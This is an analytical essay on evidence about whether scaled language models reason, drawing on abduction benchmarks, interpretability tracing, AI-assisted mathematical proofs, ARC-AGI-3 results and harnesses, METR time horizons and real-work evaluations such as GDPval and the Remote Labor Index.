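Having models write out their reasoning before answering had mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Luna's score for diagnosing medical cases rose from 62% to 66%, but its score on HypoGen, a test of writing hypotheses, fell from 79% to 71%. Each dataset had only 50 cases, so the medical gain amounts to two cases and may be noise. Across the study, written reasoning helped when a model had to link pieces of evidence and often hurt when it had to come up with an open-ended hypothesis. Longer reasoning was also associated with lower accuracy, though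 harder questions may have caused both.

Salimi and colleagues gave models 50 cases in which an investigator has to name the group behind a cyberattack. The models received the evidence in four to six batches and named a suspect after each one. They rarely dropped their first suspect as new evidence arrived, which is the result that best supports the critics. People also cling to first impressions, but a good investigator is expected to revise them. Reasoning models might do better, because the team turned off built-in reasoning for this test or set it to the minimum.

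These scores suggest that ordinary models are better at judging explanations than at coming up with them, and that they are poor at abandoning bad ones. The scores don't support the claim that statistical training can't produce abduction at all.

### Looking inside a model

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so some researchers trace the computation. In 2025, Anthropic examined how a Claude model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Partway through, the model activated an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model therefore combined two facts and hadn't just memorised the answer.

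The same project traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, and another computed its last digit. If the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them ends in 5, so the two results together give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

A memorised table of sums wouldn't need these two paths. The method is general, if unusual, and the model learned it during training without anyone describing it. But the model's explanation of its method was wrong, which is a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a record of what a network computes. Salimi and colleagues likewise treat written reasoning only as output.

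Tracing is most convincing when researchers change an internal step and the answer changes accordingly, as in the Texas example and the Othello experiments with edited boards. This shows that the step matters for that question, but not that the model uses it on other questions, let alone that it reasons well in general. Anthropic's tracing is also limited because it used a simplified copy of the network, which leaves out part of what the real one does.

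### New proofs

Mathematics offers a better test of the second prediction, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the start of the run of major results to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

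The cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s, is that in a network of points joined by lines, some set of loops uses every line exactly twice. In a tetrahedron, for example, the four triangular faces do this for all six edges. The conjecture excludes networks in which a single line is the only link between two parts, since no loop can cross that line and come back.

GPT-5.6 Sol proved a 50-year-old math conjecture in July. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's prompt had the model share the work among up to 64 agents and told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The model needed less than an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary, and said people could have found it in the 1980s.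 He traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI hadn't cited. He thinks a person would have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and moved on, whereas the model kept trying small variations.

In August, Anthropic reported a result about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important points where this function equals zero lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. The employee who prompted it wasn't a mathematician and mostly told it to keep going. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. The successful idea combined several existing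 lines of research.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of Riemann's full conjecture, which he had found with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x. Show that it stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout some very late ranges of x, where ε can be as small as one likes.
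2. Suppose that a zero lay to the right of Riemann's line, at 0.7 instead of 0.5. It would make the sum swing by roughly x^0.7. When x is a trillion, that is about 250 million, while x^0.5 is only a million. Such a zero would eventually break the limit in step 1, so there can't be one.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If none lies to the right, none lies to the left either.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood techniques, so nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked it out. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and steered Claude to the right version of the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Among other things, it suggested chaining together about √X theta lifts, operations that carry a function from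 one symmetrical setting to another. For a sum up to X = one trillion, that means about a million lifts.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he also held back a 60,000-page description in ordinary language.

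A proof checker could accept a proof of the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled this out. Experts had already vetted a Lean version of Riemann's conjecture, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the shorter version also passed.

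| Result | People's part | AI's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover (July) | Wrote the prompt | Up to 64 agents found the proof | Mathematicians read it |
| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | Gave encouragement | About 60 agents found and reviewed the proof | Mathematicians and Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Chose the approach | Supplied later key steps | Lean and independent checkers |

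The August result is better evidence of what a model can do without mathematical guidance than the Riemann proof, which is the most famous of the three. All three results drew on decades of published human work, as a human mathematician's would.

### What a proof shows about induction and abduction

The cycle double cover proof was short enough for mathematicians to follow without a checker. This counts against the objection that the model only guessed and the Lean checker did the reasoning. A critic could raise that objection because a finished proof is a deduction, and the checker is a rule-following program quite unlike a language model.

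Guessing well is also harder than the objection implies. A checker rejects false steps but accepts true ones that are useless. From x = y, anyone can validly derive x + 1 = y + 1, then x + 2 = y + 2, and so on. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten valid options at each, there are 10^100 possible paths. No computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them, so something has to pick out the promising ones.

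The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the Riemann proof to the brute-force search with which Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison describes the persistence of these systems better than how they choose what to try. Deep Blue's programmers gave it rules for judging a position, whereas a language model learns from training which lines of argument look promising.

That choice is much like abduction. A mathematician may notice that a theorem would follow if a certain inequality held, and so suspect that the inequality holds. She then deduces what it would imply for cases she can calculate and, by induction, gains confidence if the calculations agree. Claude's run in August followed much the same cycle of guessing, deriving and testing. This is hard to reconcile with Larson's view that a system trained by induction can't get beyond induction.

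The results are less clear about whether models can produce deeply new ideas. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, he still thought a proof was beyond current AI. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador says that the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell, but he finds that it makes many connections between areas. It spans 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields, a larger share than in any of the other four proofs he mapped. He warns that software sorted the steps into fields automatically, and that he isn't a mathematician.

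Mathematicians quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* are cautious. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks the proof's ingredients look completely different from those of an earlier AI proof of a weaker version, which used many familiar ideas. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with several AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed 13 intermediate claims without proving them.

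A proof can be the product of reasoning even if other people don't understand it. We wouldn't say that a human genius hadn't reasoned because her colleagues couldn't follow her. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. They have a point about what mathematics is for, but their argument doesn't settle whether a machine reasoned its way to the proof.

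A bigger caveat is that most failed attempts don't make the news. The proofs show that these systems can reason to new results, but not how often an attempt succeeds. Bloom expects that only a small proportion of open problems can be solved with existing theory and patience.

### Claimed ceilings on scale

Some researchers argue that errors will always limit these models, however large they become. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several theorems to show that hallucination, the confident invention of false answers, is inevitable.

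Their first proof lists all the models in some class and all possible questions. If model 0 answers "yes" to question 0, the proof defines the correct answer as "no". It does the same for model 1 and question 1, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong at least once, because the correct answers are defined to contradict the models. This shows that no model in the list would be right about every subject anyone could define, but not that a model must make mistakes about medicine. The same proof would work for a list of everyone who has ever lived.

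According to the second theorem, each model must be wrong infinitely often. The proof assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question, and the proof as written establishes only one error per model. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model would repair the proof, but the objection to the first theorem would still apply.

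A third theorem uses Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Any model that answers "yes" or "no" every time must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. The theorem is correct, but people can't solve the problem either, and a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid the errors.

The fourth concerns arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, which a learner can't work out from anything else. To learn m yes-or-no facts of this kind with an error rate of at most ε and a confidence of 1 − δ, the theorem says, a model needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

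(m/ε²) × log(m/δ).

The ε² seems to assume that some of the examples are wrong. If every example is right, a learner with enough memory needs to see each fact only once. For a million facts, about 18 million random examples give a 99% chance of seeing them all. The underlying point still holds, because nobody can know an arbitrary fact without having seen it. A person can look it up, and so can a model with a search tool.

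The theorems do set limits, but these apply to any computer program and mostly to people as well, so they can't show that scaling will stop short of human level. Mohsin and colleagues also say that training a model to predict text rewards plausible continuations over valid inference. This worry is more serious, but it concerns what training tends to produce, and reinforcement learning changes what training rewards.

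### Different reasoning or bad reasoning

If models reason as people do but slip more often, they should fail mostly on long problems, and less often when they can check their work. If they do something that only looks like reasoning, they should fail even on short, easy problems with slightly unusual wording, and checking shouldn't help much.

There is evidence that trained models both reason and match patterns. Their collapse on large puzzles is what one would expect if they reason but sometimes slip, and their results in mathematics show how far repeated attempts and checking can make up for slips. The trouble they had in 2024 with irrelevant remarks in questions looked more like reliance on the usual form of a question. Their tendency to stick to the first suspect in a cyberattack is harder to classify, since people do it too.

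In mathematics, the view that models reason unreliably now fits the evidence much better than the view that they don't reason. The case for reasoning is weaker in other fields, because models do worst at producing and revising explanations, and there is often no checker to catch a bad one. For scaling, it matters whether a model makes slips or fails to produce the right explanation. If its slips fall from one in 100 steps to one in 1,000, it can take about ten times as many steps before a mistake becomes likely, but it still won't identify a burst water main as the cause of a problem if it doesn't generate that explanation.

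## Evidence from puzzles built to be new to the machine

When a model explains something correctly, it may have worked the explanation out, or its training data may have included something similar. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, tries to rule out the second possibility with puzzles that no test taker has seen before. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it performs any one task. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, likewise defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

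By this definition, a program that beats everyone at Go isn't necessarily very intelligent, because its developers may have given it far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar game in ten minutes has shown more intelligence. Each ARC task therefore has its own rule, so a learner can't memorise the answer. It also has too few examples for the learner to rely on statistics. The tasks avoid language and general knowledge, and need only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that things can be inside other things.

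### From grids to games

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, uses small grids of coloured cells. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one kind of task in which the rule is to delete everything except the largest structure. People take about 30 seconds on average.

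ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules. For example, a task might include a small key that pairs each shape with a colour. The solver has to recolour the shapes elsewhere in the grid to match the key, but only those that touch an edge. People take about five minutes per task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still grids with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The goal is to copy a picture in the top left corner by lining up the container and dipping it.

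In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did by its sixth move but never inferred that it had to copy the picture, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In another, GPT-5.5 guessed that it was playing the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. Models had similar trouble with explanations in AbductionBench. ARC-AGI-3 tests this weakness well because the player has to think of possible rules and discard the wrong ones.

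### How a game becomes a score

The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

where an action is a move in the game. Thinking doesn't count. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it gets 25%, and if it takes 12, it gets 69%. The square makes blind trial and error nearly worthless.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three and fails the last two gets 40%.

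The example of 100 actions can't occur in an official run, because the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. A level that a model completes therefore earns at least (1/5)², or 4%, compared with at least 20% without the squaring. Squaring can lower a score by a factor of five at most, so a model that scored 0.5% in the spring would have scored no more than 2.5% without it. The squaring exaggerated the gap between people and machines, but there would have been a large gap without it.

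To set the baseline, the Foundation paid members of the public to play at a centre in San Francisco. There, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with 10 people on each. The Foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of its 10 players completed every level on their first try. The Foundation's claim that people can solve all 135 games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

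At first the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. The ARC Prize Foundation announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it was switching to the median player on each level, so that one lucky run would matter less. The median still includes only people who finished the level. The forum user momom2 reasonably objects in *momom2's Shortform* that ignoring the people who failed guarantees a high human score. OpenAI later estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a model that scores 100% is well ahead of the average person at these games.

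### The rise in scores

Scores on such tests can change quickly, as they did on the older ones. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that models went from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% in December 2024. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the o3 OpenAI later released, a different model from the preview, scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, compared with 60% for the average person. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

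Four years of bigger models and more text had barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-1, so the results count against scaling in the narrow sense people had in mind in 2020, though they fit scaling in the broader sense.

ARC-AGI-3 took much less time. The table gives scores on the 55 games that the Foundation keeps for testing commercial models. The standard harness is the simple set-up that the Foundation uses for every model. The last column gives the best score with settings that the model's developer provides.

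| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best score with other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
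| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, but Fable 5.2 scores highest when every model uses the same harness. Most of the dates and the highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results that the Foundation announced on 4 December.

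The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that all the leading models scored below 1% at launch under the original baseline too, so the later change of baseline can't explain the rise.

### What a model remembers between moves

In July, OpenAI published an explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens, and a single hard level can take 50 moves.

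OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

The often-quoted rise from 7.8% to 38.3% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the 7.8% comes from the private games, which are harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private games, which isn't like-for-like either. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes a note on the scorecard that compared Sol with Astra. The note put Sol at roughly 30% with OpenAI's settings, instead of the 7.8% shown.

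Whether such settings are fair depends on what the test is for. The Foundation at first refused to count any score that relied on special software, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'. For example, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let Opus 4.6 search its history of moves by writing code. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

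The *ARC-AGI-3* report presents this as evidence that hand-made strategies work on games their designers have seen and fail on new ones. The example doesn't quite fit, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that the report says the harness builders worked on. The harness may therefore have succeeded on one new game and failed on another, which would be a more ordinary result. Alexis Fox, the first author of the Duke work, later shared first place in the 2026 paper competition for a similar idea, a complete and searchable history of the game.

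The Decoder reports that Chollet now rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This seems right, because a person who forgot after each move why she had made it would also do badly, even if her reasoning was sound. But the settings differ from one company to the next, which makes their models harder to compare. The Foundation now publishes scores both with the standard harness and with what it calls a provider adapter.

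ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice matters. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, where it thought longer before each move. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning turned off. It may still have done some reasoning in its visible replies, but a model that can see what has happened so far apparently needs little extra thought to play these games well.

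However, TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. The score rose 92 points, from Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness to Astra's 99.9% with the adapter. Switching Sol to OpenAI's settings would have added about 22 points, and then replacing Sol with Astra would have added the other 70. In the opposite order, the new model adds 55 points and the adapter adds 37. Either way, most of the rise came from the change of model, and the two models came out only eight weeks apart.

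### Practice on similar puzzles

A new model may do better on these puzzles because it is better at learning in general or because it has practised on this kind of puzzle. The Foundation thinks models had already practised for its older tests, in which each colour has a number. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or the colours. The model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the colour code used in ARC.

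Developers can train a model for the test without seeing its secret puzzles. They can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. With millions of these puzzles in the training data, few tasks in the real test would still be very different from all of them.

Small specialised models show how far this kind of preparation can go. Cognizant's researchers trained a network with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data, using one chip for about four hours. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, roughly matching the o3 preview's score on the private ones. The network can't do anything else, so nobody would call it generally intelligent, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

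The ARC-AGI-3 games should be harder to prepare for. The Foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones and more difficult, and checked that one program couldn't easily solve two games. Scores on the older tests seem to be a poor guide to scores on this one. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from the harnesses, if they differed, since the adapter raised Astra's score by about 60 points at medium effort.

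There is still reason to suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly for this kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that the model was developed after the test's format had become public. Anthropic could have trained it on games of its own that reward exploring, guessing rules and correcting mistakes. The company hasn't explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the test's own games.

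The best outside check is Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less, and its score was not statistically distinguishable from those of the models Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In a game that used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

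Ning says he would expect this pattern from training on data specific to the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The test is only one small benchmark, and it covers Opus 5, not the models that later reached nearly 100%. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who treats an ARC score as a measure of general learning ability.

Broader tests of Astra also gave conflicting results. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, ranked Astra first. Artificial Analysis, which tests knowledge, programming and reading comprehension, gave it 61 points, the same as Sol. Both results can be right, because a model could become much better at learning unfamiliar games without knowing more facts or reading more carefully. But they suggest that not all of Astra's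 abilities improved as much as its performance on ARC-AGI-3.

Practice is not necessarily cheating either. People who have played many video games presumably find these easier too. If training on thousands of invented games teaches a model to explore, form a theory and test it, the model has learned a useful skill. General intelligence depends on how far beyond those games the skill still works, and Witness suggests that for Opus 5 it was not very far.

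### Scale, training or memory

Memory settings account for part of the rise, as the comparison of Sol and Astra shows. The effects of a bigger model and better training are much harder to separate, because the companies have published so little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. All three probably helped, and nothing OpenAI has announced amounts to a new basic method. ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks like a success for scaling, broadly defined, unless the companies used an undisclosed method that falls outside that definition.

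The 2026 competitions show that high scores on these puzzles don't require a huge model. Entries must run offline, so they can't use the big commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. According to ARC Prize, Tufa's leading entry in June was a small open model that plays by writing and running code. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% in 2025. These systems are built for the test, so they are better evidence about what the puzzles require than about general intelligence. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

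The results weaken one of the Foundation's own arguments. Its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what they knew, and the April report on ARC-AGI-3 said that human reasoning was not limited in this way. But ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to need almost no knowledge, and the models mastered it within months. The argument holds only if practice on similar games gave the models the knowledge they lacked.

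Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. In one game it noted the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this vindication for his long campaign for symbolic models of the world. The claim is partly justified, because he had said that machines would need such models. But he had also expected them to require a separate component with explicit symbols, and Astra writes its symbols as text. He thinks the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

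The test also falls short of Chollet's standard because it measures efficiency by counting moves. This leaves out the computation a model uses and its training, in which models need vastly more experience than people. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game. The human testers received about $13 to $16 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved. Computation prices tend to fall quickly, so the difference in cost matters less than the difference in training experience.

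In the spring, before the scores rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He held to that view after Astra's result, when he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward. The Foundation calls Astra a step change and real progress in generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness.

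Some researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* are more dismissive and attribute the record scores to heavy optimisation of the prompts and software. That does not easily explain why Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, eight times Sol's score.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Every ARC test so far has used puzzles that ordinary people find fairly easy and machines find hard, but these new tasks may not be easy for people.

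## Evidence from real work, open-ended judgement and the physical world

Most paid work lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the ARC games. A client may not know what she wants until she sees it, and two good editors may disagree about which draft is better. If scaling produces general ability, models should be improving at this kind of work too. If it mainly produces skill at tasks that reinforcement learning can score, they should be improving faster where a computer can check the answer.

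### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of AI's progress on work tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

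METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and software marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a ten-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

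The first five figures in the table come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from METR's 20 November update, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
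| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could help determine its upper limit. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves.

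Lengthening tasks by the same multiple also doesn't always make them harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range, so the later gains are more impressive than a straight line on the chart suggests.

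Critics have objected more to the tasks than to the curve. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also considers the human sample small and unrepresentative. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. METR largely agrees about the limits. It says that its time horizons don't describe all intellectual work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole.

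### From test tasks to a company's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on its researchers' own tasks, which allows a comparison with messier work. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates in each month, and treating the tasks as three and six hours long, gives a rough estimate of the implied time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
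| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It would have grown almost fourfold at METR's doubling time, so performance on real work was clearly improving, but somewhat more slowly, and the 80% horizon hardly moved.

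Those 80% figures are extrapolated from much longer tasks, but the October figure is close to another estimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving.

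He is right that a work-week horizon doesn't mean a model can do a colleague's work for a week. But much of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. A 40-hour METR task could therefore be a four-hour job for an expert at OpenAI, which would account for most of the difference at a 50% success rate.

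The 80% horizon is also a poor measure when failures have little to do with task length. If one request in four is too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% success, even on five-minute tasks. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low score for code is surprising if checkable work is always easier for models, since code is easier to check than communication. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, and people may tolerate a clumsy summary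 more readily than a bug.

### What paying clients would accept

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers a wider range of jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote assignments based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in just under half the comparisons, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9%. OpenAI has since made a second version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. On this version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

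The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower estimate of AI's ability. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good.

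GPT-5.2 managed this on 2.5% of freelance projects, although it had matched or beaten experts on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. The gap is partly because GDPval assignments come with most of the relevant context and usually end in a document, whereas many freelance projects require a model to operate design software and notice what looks wrong. A single figure for how much paid work AI can do would therefore mean very little.

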